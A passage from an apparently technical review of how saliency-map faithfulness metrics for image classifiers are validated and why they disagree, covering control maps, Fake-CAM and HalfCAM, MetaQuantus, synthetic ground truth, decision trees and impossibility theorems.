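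Gomez and Mouchère report that all the changes for this combination of masked images and focal loss were statistically significant when they ranked all 12 methods. But their test is too lenient. They resampled the images 5,000 times for each network, calculated alpha each time, and compared the two sets of 5,000 values as if each value were an independent observation. With that many resamples, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. They also seem to have trained only one network per dataset for each setting, so chance variation in training could account for some of the smaller changes.

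Another experiment gives better evidence that the masked images had a real effect. Gomez and Mouchère gradually increased the weight of masked images in training on the car photographs, and alpha rose as they did so for five of the eight metrics. The metrics that blur the image reached almost their full gain at a tenth of the maximum weight, whereas deletion and the reversed Average Drop improved steadily. Gomez and Mouchère suggest that the network adapts to blur more easily because blurring leaves the coarse content of the image visible.

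### Higher alpha without an easier choice

A more consistent ranking should let an evaluator find the best method with fewer images. For two of the training settings, the table compares the change in alpha with the share of test images that Gomez and Mouchère needed to identify a stable best method.

| Training | Grad-CAM family, alpha | Grad-CAM family, images needed | Altering the image, alpha | Altering the image, images needed |
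|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 47% | – | 70% |
| Masked images and focal loss | +0.02 | 29% | +0.11 | 76% |
| Adversarial images and focal loss | +0.07 | 60% | −0.01 | 55% |

In both groups, the setting with the larger gain in alpha required more images than ordinary training did, and the other setting required fewer. This can happen because alpha depends on the whole ranking, while the number of images required depends only on how clearly one method leads. For example, if two of four methods are equally likely to rank first or second on each image and the other two always rank third and fourth, alpha is 0.90 even though no single method is best.

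The lead did become clearer in one case, deletion on the bird photographs. Among the four methods that alter the image, RISE ranked first on about 60% of the images when the network had ordinary training, and on more than 80% when it was trained with masked images and focal loss. But RISE makes its maps by running the network on thousands of masked copies of the image, so a network that handles masked images well may simply let RISE produce better maps.

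Alpha can rise because the metric has become more precise or because the methods have become easier to tell apart, and it doesn't show which. Measuring the spread of the scores might help. If the gap between methods widened while the variation from image to image stayed the same, that would suggest the methods had become easier to tell apart.

The training masks might also introduce a bias. They follow a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, which is also where Grad-CAM gets its maps. Masks based on Grad-CAM may therefore resemble the training masks more than masks based on integrated gradients do. That difference would recur on every image and artificially raise agreement. The random training masks in *F-Fidelity* avoid this problem.

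A metric can be almost perfectly consistent and still be wrong. In the noise test from *F-Fidelity*, ROAR under MoRF ranked Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100 in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order, with very little variation between runs.

### Whether the results apply to the original network

A saliency map of a retrained network explains that network. It may not explain the original, even if both give the same answers. Take the four-pixel classifier, s = 0.5·x1 + 0.4·x2·x3 + 0.1·x4, in which pixels 2 and 3 matter only together. Training on masked images discourages this kind of dependence, because either pixel may be missing. Suppose the retrained classifier is

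s = 0.5·x1 + 0.2·x2 + 0.2·x3 + 0.1·x4.

With every pixel at 1, both classifiers return 1.0, but removing pixel 2 lowers the original's score by 0.4 and the retrained one's by 0.2. Gradient times input and Shapley values gave maps A and B for the original. For the retrained classifier, both give (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1), and single-pixel correlation is 1 for either method. The methods now agree because the retrained classifier contains no interaction; the metric itself has not changed. If the new map were used to predict the effect of removing pixel 2 from the original, it would give a drop of 0.2, half the actual drop.

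Comparing the two networks' outputs on complete images wouldn't reveal this change, so it is important to compare how they work internally. Hesse and colleagues did this in part for trained networks that they fine-tuned on images with one missing patch. They chose random channels in the last convolutional layer and found the images that activated each channel most strongly. These images were more or less the same before and after fine-tuning, which suggests that the networks kept their features, but not that they still combined them in the same way.

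Gomez and Mouchère altered the training much more, since their masks could hide almost the whole image. They report the new networks' accuracy and calibration, but don't compare those networks' features or maps with those of the ordinary networks. On the bird photographs, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.0% with all three changes, so some predictions must have changed.

Choosing a saliency method requires less similarity between the networks than relying on individual maps does, because the ranking of methods could carry over even if the maps did not. The light fine-tuning by Hesse and colleagues mostly preserved the ranking, whereas Duan and colleagues found that rankings rarely carried over between different architectures. Gomez and Mouchère kept the architecture the same, so their case lies between these two. One way to test whether the ranking carries over there would be to score the same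 methods on both networks with a metric that removes nothing, such as precision on mosaics.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes avoiding the mismatch for text by using the retrained network itself, and reports that fine-tuning with masked words did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets. In Gomez and Mouchère's experiments with images, the effect on accuracy depended on the data. Adding masked images alone lowered accuracy on the bird photographs from 76.6% to 74.1%, but accuracy on the car photographs rose from 87.1% to 87.5%.

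## Do the metrics favour maps that are known to be better?

The experimenters could tell that ROAR had reversed the ranking in the *F-Fidelity* noise test only because they had deliberately degraded some of the maps and so knew the correct order in advance. Any test of a metric's validity needs at least two maps and a reason, independent of the metric, to call one of them better. Such a reason is easiest to find for maps that can't explain any network.

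### Control maps among real methods

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues applied 14 metrics to nine saliency methods and three control maps. The controls were random values, the output of a Sobel edge detector, and a Gaussian blob that was brightest in the centre and identical for every image. The experiments used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50. Six of the metrics measure faithfulness by removing or adding pixels.

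None of the three controls is designed to find the pixels that the network relies on, so Stassin and colleagues expected each faithfulness metric to rank them all near the bottom. No metric did so for every network and dataset. With a ResNet-50, two MoRF metrics ranked the random map highly, although one removes scattered pixels and the other removes patches. The monotonicity metric adds pixels in order of increasing relevance and counts how often the classifier's confidence rises. It ranked the Gaussian blob best on one dataset and worst on another.

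These results are weaker evidence against the metrics than they seem, because a map that ignores the network can still be right by accident. Objects in photographs tend to be near the middle, so a blob there may cover more of the evidence the network uses than a poor saliency map does. Networks also use edges, so the Sobel map may be partly right too.

A saliency map can be worse than random. For the four-pixel classifier, removing the pixels in a random order gives an average AOPC of 0.57, while the map with pixels 1 and 4 swapped gives 0.42. A metric that ranks random values above that swapped map is therefore working correctly.

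But this defence justifies the random map's good rank only if it applies to several of the nine methods, all of which are in common use. The speckle that a random order of removal leaves on the photograph is a more likely cause of the good rank. Stassin and colleagues observe that gradient-based methods, whose maps also have scattered high values, usually outperform the others on these metrics. They advise using the metrics only to compare methods that produce similar maps.

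The controls also exposed faults in metrics that do not measure faithfulness. The random map did well on the weight randomisation test, as expected from the objection by Binder and colleagues. One stability metric, which divides the change in the map by the change in the image, rated the edge detector among the best methods.

### A map that is white almost everywhere

In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built a worthless map to exploit a particular weakness in the metrics. Their Fake-CAM gives every pixel the value 1 except the top-left one, which gets 0. Multiplying a photograph by this map blackens that pixel and changes nothing else.

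They compared Fake-CAM with Grad-CAM and its relatives on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Besides Average Drop, deletion and insertion, they calculated Average Increase, the share of images for which the multiplication raises the classifier's confidence. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50, in percent.

| Saliency method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
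|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.4 | 47.5 | 38.1 | 38.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 33.0 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 12.8 | 40.6 | 14.1 | 53.5 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 46.0 | 13.3 | 54.2 |

Fake-CAM scores best on both of the first two metrics. Its Average Drop is near zero because its map is almost uniform, and a uniform map scores 0%. Its Average Increase result is more surprising, but is probably due to chance. Blackening a corner pixel raises or lowers the confidence by a tiny amount, and the metric counts every rise, however small. A map of all ones would score 0% on Average Increase because the confidence wouldn't change.

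Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both Average Drop and Average Increase for all six networks they tested. Their results support this for Average Drop, but Score-CAM had a higher Average Increase than Fake-CAM on two of the networks, ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101.

Fake-CAM ranked last on both deletion and insertion with the ResNet-50, as it should. But on a VGG-16, its insertion score was 35.7%, higher than three of the five real methods, including Grad-CAM at 19.6%. Nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels are tied, so the program must have inserted them in an arbitrary order, and that order scored higher than Grad-CAM's. Either the insertion score was a poor measure of Grad-CAM's maps or the maps were poor on this network, and we can't tell which from this test.

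To repair Average Drop, Poppi and colleagues combined it with two other quantities. Complexity is the total relevance in the map, as a fraction of the maximum. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map, which the same method makes after the first has darkened the image. The combined score, ADCC, is their harmonic mean:

ADCC = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − drop)].

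ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to 0 if any of its components is. One component is 1 − complexity. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is 0.01%, compared with 75% to 78% for the real methods in the table.

The repair works against Fake-CAM but not against a slightly different fake. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, tested HalfCAM, a map with the value 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Those two pixels keep the rest at 0.5 when evaluators rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. HalfCAM's complexity is 0.5, about the same as that of Grad-CAM++ on some networks, and its coherency is 1 because the map never changes. If dimming the photograph by half lowers the classifier's confidence by 10%, ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.73. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's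 Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

ROAD gave low scores to HalfCAM, to random values and to a map like Fake-CAM. Domeniconi and colleagues used a version that takes the difference between the LeRF and MoRF results, which is close to 0 for any map whose ranking of pixels carries no information. This is a useful safeguard, but it only catches uninformative maps, and most evaluators want to compare maps that contain some information.

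Researchers have continued to use the vulnerable metrics. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) described drawbacks of complexity and coherency and pointed out that ADCC inherits them. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) repeats the warning about Fake-CAM and calls for better metrics, but two of its three main measures are ADCC and Average Increase.

### Scores that should stay put, and scores that should fall

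Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, try to test a metric without any map of known quality. Their procedure, MetaQuantus, alters the image or the network and compares the metric's scores before and after. The scores should hardly move after a slight alteration, which leaves the classifier's answer unchanged, and should get worse after a disruptive one, which changes the answer. For images, a slight alteration might add random noise of at most 0.001 per pixel, and a disruptive one might add up to 1. For networks, MetaQuantus multiplies the weights by random numbers, which stay close to 1 in the slight version and vary widely in the disruptive one.

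MetaQuantus averages four results into an overall score, where 1 is best. Two come from a statistical test of whether the scores have the same distribution before and after an alteration, run once for slight alterations and once for disruptive ones. The third is the share of the saliency methods' ranks that stay the same after a slight alteration. The fourth is the share of scores that get worse after a disruptive alteration.

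The table shows some of the ImageNet results for three saliency methods. In cells with two values, one is for altered images and the other for altered networks. Faithfulness Correlation is closely related to Sensitivity-n.

| Metric | Overall score | Ranks unchanged after slight alteration | Scores worse after disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.48 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.55 |
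| Pixel flipping (MoRF) | 0.70 | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.57, 0.86 |
| Pointing game | 0.54 | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.20, 0.03 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.45, 0.02 |
| Weight randomisation test | 0.70 | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.72, 0.54 |

A metric that ranked three methods at random would leave a third of the ranks unchanged by chance. Faithfulness Correlation did no better, even though the noise was too faint to change the classifier's prediction, so its ranking for a single image is close to useless in this setting. This is probably because it chooses pixel sets at random, and a new draw gives a new score even for the same image.

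The overall score is harder to interpret, because 1 isn't a realistic target. If a slight alteration raises the score on some images and lowers it on others at random, the p-value from the statistical test is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. Most of the metrics scored about 0.5 on this part. An ideal metric would therefore be expected to score about 0.875 overall.

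I would expect a bigger problem with disruption, which the four-pixel classifier makes plain.

A good saliency method can explain a disrupted network faithfully. Suppose the disruption scrambles the classifier's coefficients. Removing one pixel at a time produces an exactly correct map for the scrambled classifier, and single-pixel correlation still gives that map a score of 1. MetaQuantus would count the unchanged score as a failure, although the score is correct both times.

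Ties cause a similar problem for the pointing game. If the brightest pixel lies on the object both before and after the disruption, the score stays the same, and MetaQuantus counts this as a failure to react. Hedström and colleagues attribute the game's low MetaQuantus scores to large object masks, which almost any map can hit. They also caution that a high MetaQuantus score doesn't establish that a metric is valid.

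### Planting the answer in the images

A researcher who makes the images can decide what the classes will depend on. Most experiments with such images test saliency methods. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) presents a dataset of objects pasted into scenes, along with networks for which the relative importance of the features is known. For example, an object should matter more to a network that classifies objects than to one that classifies scenes. Some saliency methods were more likely than others to highlight features that didn't matter.

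In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modify existing datasets so that they know which features a model must use. They report several faults in saliency maps and in two other kinds of explanation. In CLEVR-XAI (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2022), a network answers questions about computer-generated scenes. According to Vandersmissen and Oramas, the map should highlight the object that the question is about.

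We can test a saliency method by checking whether it finds a planted feature. To test a metric as well, we have to score the same maps with it and check whether its ranking matches the one based on the known answer. *AttributionLab* (2023), a fully synthetic test environment, makes this comparison possible by reporting insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-n results next to scores based on the known answer.

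Domeniconi and colleagues made the comparison directly. They drew circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes share the same set of backgrounds, so a network can't use the background to tell them apart. Four networks trained on the task reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers applied ten saliency methods, measured how closely each map matched the outline of the shape, and calculated how well each metric's scores correlated with that match.

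They repeated the exercise on FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset of birds made of separate parts. The dataset's own quality score averages how well a map captures the parts the network needs, how closely the relevance of each part correlates with the effect of removing it, and how well the map highlights the right parts when the class changes.

Average Drop had the lowest correlation with the known answer on both datasets. The Fake-CAM test also counts against it, and because the two tests have little in common, the case against Average Drop is stronger than the case against any other metric here. ROAD did well on both datasets. Domeniconi and colleagues also tested their own metric, ARCC, which replaces Average Drop with ROAD in the formula for ADCC. ARCC had the highest correlation on the shapes and was about equal to ROAD on the birds.

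ARCC's lead on the shapes may come partly from how the test measures a match. Domeniconi and colleagues use cosine similarity. If a map has the value 1 over a region that includes the whole shape and 0 elsewhere, the similarity is the square root of the ratio of the shape's area to the region's area. For a shape that fills 1% of the image, a region that fills 16% scores 0.25 and one that fills 4% scores 0.5. ARCC's complexity term also favours smaller regions, while ROAD ignores the size of the values. Domeniconi and colleagues included very small shapes to challenge coarse maps, so a metric that only favoured compact maps would also do well.

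The outline of a shape is also an imperfect ground truth. To tell an empty square from a filled one, a network has to use the inside of the square, which is only background when the square is empty. A faithful map might mark those background pixels, but a mask that covers only the drawn lines would count them as errors. An accuracy of 99% also doesn't show whether a network uses the whole square or just a corner.

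The FunnyBirds result has a different weakness. One of the three parts of its score measures the effect of removing something, so it shares an assumption with ROAD, and some agreement between them is expected. However, because the birds are computer-generated, they can be drawn without a beak instead of having the beak painted over, which avoids the problem of fill values.

### Reading the answer from a decision tree

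Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, replaced the neural network with a decision tree. The tree applies a series of tests to single pixels, such as whether pixel 500 is brighter than some threshold. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the output. Anyone can follow the path an image takes and list the pixels the tree used.

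The images are 128 by 128 pixels and contain circles, squares and crosses. The tree predicts a number that depends on how many of each there are, so it isn't strictly a classifier. The background is black in the first experiment and a photograph of a texture in the second. Each tree learned from 50,000 images, and the researchers scored maps for another 2,000. A map gives relevance only to the pixels tested on the image's path through the tree, weighted by how well each question sorts the training data.

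Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard these maps as perfectly faithful, so they expected perfect scores. The table shows the average scores. They call AOPC "Region Perturbation" and single-pixel correlation "Faithfulness Estimate".

| Metric | Score expected for a perfect map | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
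| Single-pixel correlation | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four metrics is reliable enough for real use. The experiment is important because the researchers know exactly how the model works, but the conclusion depends on what score a perfect map should get.

It is a mistake to expect an AOPC score of 1, since even the best removal order scored only 0.68 on the four-pixel classifier. In a regression tree, the output may not fall at all, because blackening a pixel can send the image to a leaf with a higher value. An average of 0.22 is therefore not evidence that the metric has failed.

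The expected correlation of 1 is also doubtful, as a small decision tree shows. The tree first tests pixel 1. If pixel 1 is white, the tree tests pixel 2 and returns 1 for white or 0.8 for black. If pixel 1 is black, the tree tests pixel 3 and returns 1 for white or 0 for black. Suppose the four leaves are equally common in the training data and we want to explain an image in which all three pixels are white.

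| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance from the path | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Fall in output when the pixel turns black | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The relevance values are the amounts by which splitting on pixels 1 and 2 reduces the variance of the outputs. Pixel 1 has the highest relevance because it best separates high outputs from low ones. But turning pixel 1 black doesn't change the output for this image, which moves to the other branch and again reaches a leaf with the value 1. The single-pixel correlation is −0.28. The map correctly shows which pixels the tree used, and the metric correctly shows that the map doesn't predict the effect of removing them. As with maps A and B, both results are correct, and they differ because they measure different things.

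Infidelity also has a problem of scale with these maps. It compares the sizes of the relevance values with changes in the output, but the weights on the path measure how well a question sorts the training data, so there is no reason for them to be on the same scale as the output changes. On the black backgrounds, infidelity ranged from 0 to 481 for individual images, and some of that spread may come from this mismatch.

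Comparing the two datasets avoids part of this difficulty, because both experiments use the same kind of model and the same kind of map. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that all four metrics did much worse on the textured backgrounds, and they attribute this to off-distribution images. Their figures show this drop for three of the metrics, but AOPC rose slightly. Off-distribution images also can't affect a tree in quite the same way as a convolutional network. A black patch on a textured background creates edges that a convolutional network will respond to, whereas a tree's output depends only on the pixels it tests.

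Miró-Nicolau and colleagues scored only correct maps, so their experiment doesn't show whether the metrics score correct maps above wrong ones, the comparison that matters most to someone choosing between maps. If single-pixel correlation gives a correct map 0.49, it is useful despite never reaching 1 if maps with the relevance in the wrong place get 0.05, but useless if they also get 0.49. Shuffling the relevance among the pixels of each map and scoring the result would settle this with little work, since the trees and the data are public.

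### From simple models to ordinary networks

Maps from these trees consist of a few pixels scattered over the image. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that trees pick up patterns across the whole image, while convolutional networks detect local ones. A metric that works on patches might suit a convolutional network but fail on a tree, or the reverse. Tomsett and colleagues had the same problem in their early trial with known answers. Vandersmissen and Oramas used ImageNet photographs because they also see limited guarantees that findings from synthetic data apply to realistic settings.

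Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, however, argue that if the metrics perform poorly in such a simple setting, they will do worse in a realistic one. Whether this follows depends on why they perform poorly. Average Drop's formula gives a map of ones a perfect score on any network. But a low correlation caused by two branches of a tree having similar outputs may not occur in a ResNet-50.

Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, write that synthetic benchmarks can identify incorrect saliency methods but can't confirm that a method is correct. The same should hold for metrics, so one that does well on synthetic images may still be unreliable on photographs. ROAD's high correlation on geometric shapes is encouraging, but the evidence in those images is a single compact object, while the evidence that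 a photograph shows a kitchen may be spread across the whole image.

Hedström and colleagues note that even when researchers plant the answer in data they design, the features they label as relevant may not be the ones the model uses. Only perfect knowledge of the model would guarantee a match. A decision tree offers that knowledge but is unlike the networks people want to explain. A network trained on designed images is more realistic, but researchers are less certain how it decides.

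A backdoor trigger is a possible compromise. The experimenter adds a small patch, such as a yellow square, to some ordinary training photographs and changes their labels to "frog". The trained network labels most photographs containing the square "frog" and classifies other photographs as usual. If removing the square from a photograph of a cat changes the prediction from "frog" back to "cat", the square caused the "frog" prediction. For that prediction, a valid metric should rank a map that marks the square above one that marks the cat. This tests the metric on a realistic network, but only with a strong, compact cue, and most evidence in photographs is neither strong nor compact.

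### Whether better scores help people

People use saliency maps to decide whether to trust a classifier, so one might judge a metric by whether the maps it scores highly lead to better decisions. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021) tested this for two saliency methods, Grad-CAM and EP (which looks for the part of an image that best preserves the class score). For 150 correctly classified images from each dataset, the researchers compared the accuracy of people who had seen the maps with the maps' scores on the pointing game and on two measures of how well the highlighted region matches the object's location.

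In one setting, the correlations with people's accuracy were 0.22, 0.21 and 0.15. Even the highest accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. In the other settings, the correlations were close to zero, between −0.12 and 0.07. Both saliency methods scored among the best on these metrics, so a developer who relied on the scores would have expected better results.

All three metrics measure whether a map highlights the object, not whether it is faithful to the model. The result therefore doesn't show that faithfulness metrics such as AOPC or ROAD would also fail to predict people's accuracy, but it does weaken the case for using localisation as a substitute for a user study.

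A faithfulness metric might be valid and still do no better in such an experiment, because a faithful map can be unhelpful. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that someone who expects to see a tumor may dismiss a map that correctly shows the classifier relied on an irrelevant mark on the X-ray.

A map can also be faithful but too complicated to use, as Hedström and colleagues point out. The maps from the decision trees are an extreme case. They show exactly which pixels the tree used, but a person can learn almost nothing about why the tree gave its answer from a few dots scattered over a picture of circles and crosses. And a map shows only where the evidence is. If a network confuses two breeds of dog, the map may correctly mark the head in every photograph without showing which feature of the head caused the error.

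The choice of images also matters. If a study uses only correctly classified images, anything that makes people more willing to accept the network's label will improve their accuracy, even an unfaithful map. Suppose the network recognises a cat by its litter box. A map that highlights a believable part of the cat would improve people's accuracy, while a faithful map that highlights the litter box might lead them to reject the correct label. A more direct test of faithfulness would ask people to use the map to predict what the classifier will do when someone removes the litter box from the picture.

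## Why do the metrics disagree, and how should one choose among them?

For the four-pixel classifier, map A, which shows the effect of removing each pixel alone, scored higher on metrics that remove one pixel at a time. Map B, which shows each pixel's share of the score, did better on metrics that remove large groups. Neither result contained noise. On real networks, fill values and sampling error also cause disagreement. Researchers have proposed three main explanations, which lead to different advice for someone whose metrics rank two maps in opposite orders.

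### One property, measured badly

If faithfulness is a single property, disagreement between metrics must come from errors in them, and better metrics should agree more. Some evidence supports this. When Rong and colleagues better concealed which pixels had been removed, the rank correlation between MoRF and LeRF rankings rose from about 0 to about 0.6. After Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned a network on altered images, the choice of fill value hardly affected the ranking. If the metrics measured unrelated properties, fixing known faults would be unlikely to bring their results closer together.

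Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, call for standard, reliable metrics. They argue that the current variety of metrics makes studies hard to compare and leaves room for manipulation. They also argue that companies will struggle to show compliance with laws such as the EU AI Act, whose Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent. But they want metrics adapted to each field of use.

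Better measurement can't remove all of the disagreement, though, because the scores for maps A and B were exact and still conflicted.

### Several properties, reported side by side

A saliency map can be stable but unfaithful, or faithful but too cluttered to read. If metrics measure different properties, it is unsurprising that they sometimes conflict. In that case, an evaluator should report the score on each metric and let readers decide which properties matter to them.

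The best-known list of properties is the Co-12, which Meike Nauta and colleagues drew from a large literature review. Dembinsky and colleagues list the twelve as correctness (faithfulness), output-completeness, consistency, continuity (stability), contrastivity, covariate complexity, compactness, composition, confidence, context, coherence and controllability.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, applied this approach to maps that explain a model's uncertainty instead of its prediction, using handwritten digits and a table of wine data. They measured four of the twelve properties, leaving out those that depend on the application, require users or raise conceptual problems. They added a fifth, conveyance, which is whether the map reflects an increase in the model's uncertainty. Gradient-based methods did better on consistency and conveyance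 than methods that alter the input. Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single metric is enough, but their framework also combines the results into an overall score. Any such score needs weights, and whoever chooses them decides how much each property matters, whereas a profile leaves that decision to the reader.

The number of properties isn't settled either. Dembinsky and colleagues use seven, and Seth and Sankarapu use six. A more serious limitation is that deletion, insertion, single-pixel correlation and infidelity all fall under correctness. A profile can explain why deletion and max-sensitivity disagree, because they measure different properties, but it can't explain a disagreement between deletion and insertion.

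### A requirement that leaves the question open

An explanation can be accurate only if it has a definite meaning, but a saliency map can be read in several ways. If the map highlights a litter box in an image classified as "cat", it could mean that removing the box would lower the "cat" score, that the box alone would be enough for the label, or that the box accounts for a certain share of the score. In 2021, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and proposed completing it with the causal story that people read into an explanation. Shanklin and colleagues develop this idea and argue that the purpose of an explanation should determine which claim an evaluator tests.

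They split a faithfulness metric into three components:

- the comparisons, which are the altered inputs that the evaluator tests (ν);
- the assessment, which is how the model's response to each altered input counts for or against the explanation (ℓ);
- the aggregation, which is how the assessments combine into one number (𝒜).

For an explanation e, an input x and a model score s, the result is

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜[ℓ(ω; s)], over comparisons ω drawn from ν.

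Shanklin and colleagues call this the faithfulness functional. They add conditions that keep the components separate. The evaluator must choose comparisons without first seeing the model's scores for them, and the assessment can depend only on the scores of the original and the altered input. Improving one assessment must never lower the total, and the explanation must affect the comparisons or the assessment. They rewrite eight existing metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The table shows four of them that evaluators use on images.

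| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Images with a random change | Squared gap between predicted and actual fall, made negative | Mean |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Images with a random set of n pixels replaced | Actual fall, paired with the set's total relevance | Correlation |
| AOPC (MoRF) | Images with the top-ranked regions replaced, at each step | Fall in the score | Mean |
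| Insertion | Blurred images with the top-ranked pixels restored, at each step | Score of the altered image | Mean |

Infidelity and Faithfulness Correlation test how well the map predicts changes in the classifier's output on altered images chosen without it, while AOPC and insertion use the map to choose which altered images to test.

The functional doesn't cover every saliency metric. Shanklin and colleagues exclude ROAR because it retrains the model. The pointing game and max-sensitivity also don't fit the conditions, because neither assesses the model's scores. The functional separates the different claims within faithfulness, and a profile of properties is still useful for the metrics it doesn't cover.

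### When two metrics rank maps in opposite orders

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if they rank some pair of explanations in strictly opposite orders for at least one model score and input, so a tie on either metric doesn't count.

Their proof uses a model with four features, each present or absent. The score is 20 when all four are present. Removing only feature 1 lowers it by 12, only feature 2 by 3, only feature 3 by 2, and only feature 4 by 1. Because the features interact, the score is 1 when only features 1 and 2 remain, 7 when only 2 and 3 remain, 6 when only 3 and 4 remain, and 5 when only 1 and 4 remain. They compare three maps on infidelity for single removals and on two metrics developed for text, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the fall in the score when only the map's top two features remain, and comprehensiveness is the fall when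 those two are removed.

| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each metric, even though every score is exact. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness resemble insertion and deletion done in a single step, so similar conflicts can arise on images.

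However, two metrics are non-equivalent if they conflict on even one example, so they could still agree on almost every photograph. Only measured correlations can show how often they conflict in practice.

Shanklin and colleagues also argue that the conflicts are not mainly measurement error, because their formula reproduces each metric exactly. This argument is weaker than it looks, since the formula can reproduce a badly designed metric just as exactly. Average Drop appears to satisfy all their conditions, yet it gives a perfect score to a map that highlights everything. AOPC with black fill and AOPC with noise also count as different specifications under the formula, although hardly anyone who presents a saliency map means to make a claim about black fill in particular. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of what replaces the removed pixels may sometimes be a matter of measurement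 rather than specification.

The three explanations are compatible, and an evaluator can sort a given conflict by looking at how the two metrics differ. If they differ only in a detail that no user cares about, such as whether removed pixels are filled with black or grey, the conflict is a measurement problem and the evaluator should try to reduce it. Deletion and insertion test different claims about the same map, so the evaluator has to choose the claim that matters or report both results. Deletion and max-sensitivity measure different properties, so someone who needs both properties should look at both metrics.

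### How far the purpose settles the question

Shanklin and colleagues test their proposal on credit decisions, where US law requires a lender to give the main reasons for rejecting an applicant. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, which compare the applicant with an approved reference profile. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Shapley values are then 2 each for short history and high credit use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors.

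The conflict between maps A and B arises again with these notices. They are meant to help people find errors and improve their applications, which favours reporting the effect of changing one factor. But if either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so this method would give both a value of zero. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice supports a reference profile close to the threshold for approval, but doesn't settle how to treat interactions between factors.

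Developers of image classifiers usually have less guidance than credit law provides. A developer's purpose may rule out some metrics but leave several that are equally defensible.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies what a user can infer from a map about how a model responds to small changes to an input. Its main theorem covers any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, the value the method assigns to a feature depends only on that feature's function.

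Suppose a user wants to know whether brightening a pixel slightly would raise or lower the score, and sees only the map. Sensitivity and specificity are the user's chances of answering correctly in each of the two cases, for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The two chances therefore add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The same limit applies to any other pair of local behaviours the user might want to tell apart.

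An example with one pixel shows why. The pixel's value is 0.5 and its baseline is 0. Model 1 has the score 0.8x. Model 2's score rises by 1.25 per unit until x = 0.4 and then falls by 1 per unit. Both models return 0 at the baseline and 0.4 at the pixel's actual value, so any complete method must give the pixel an attribution of 0.4 in both. Despite these equal attributions, brightening the pixel to 0.55 raises the score to 0.44 in model 1 and lowers it to 0.35 in model 2. Linearity extends the argument to models with many pixels.

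The theorem requires the baseline to lie outside the range of input changes the user is asking about. It also requires a class of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, and neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The theorem concerns the worst case, so trained networks might be easier to interpret.

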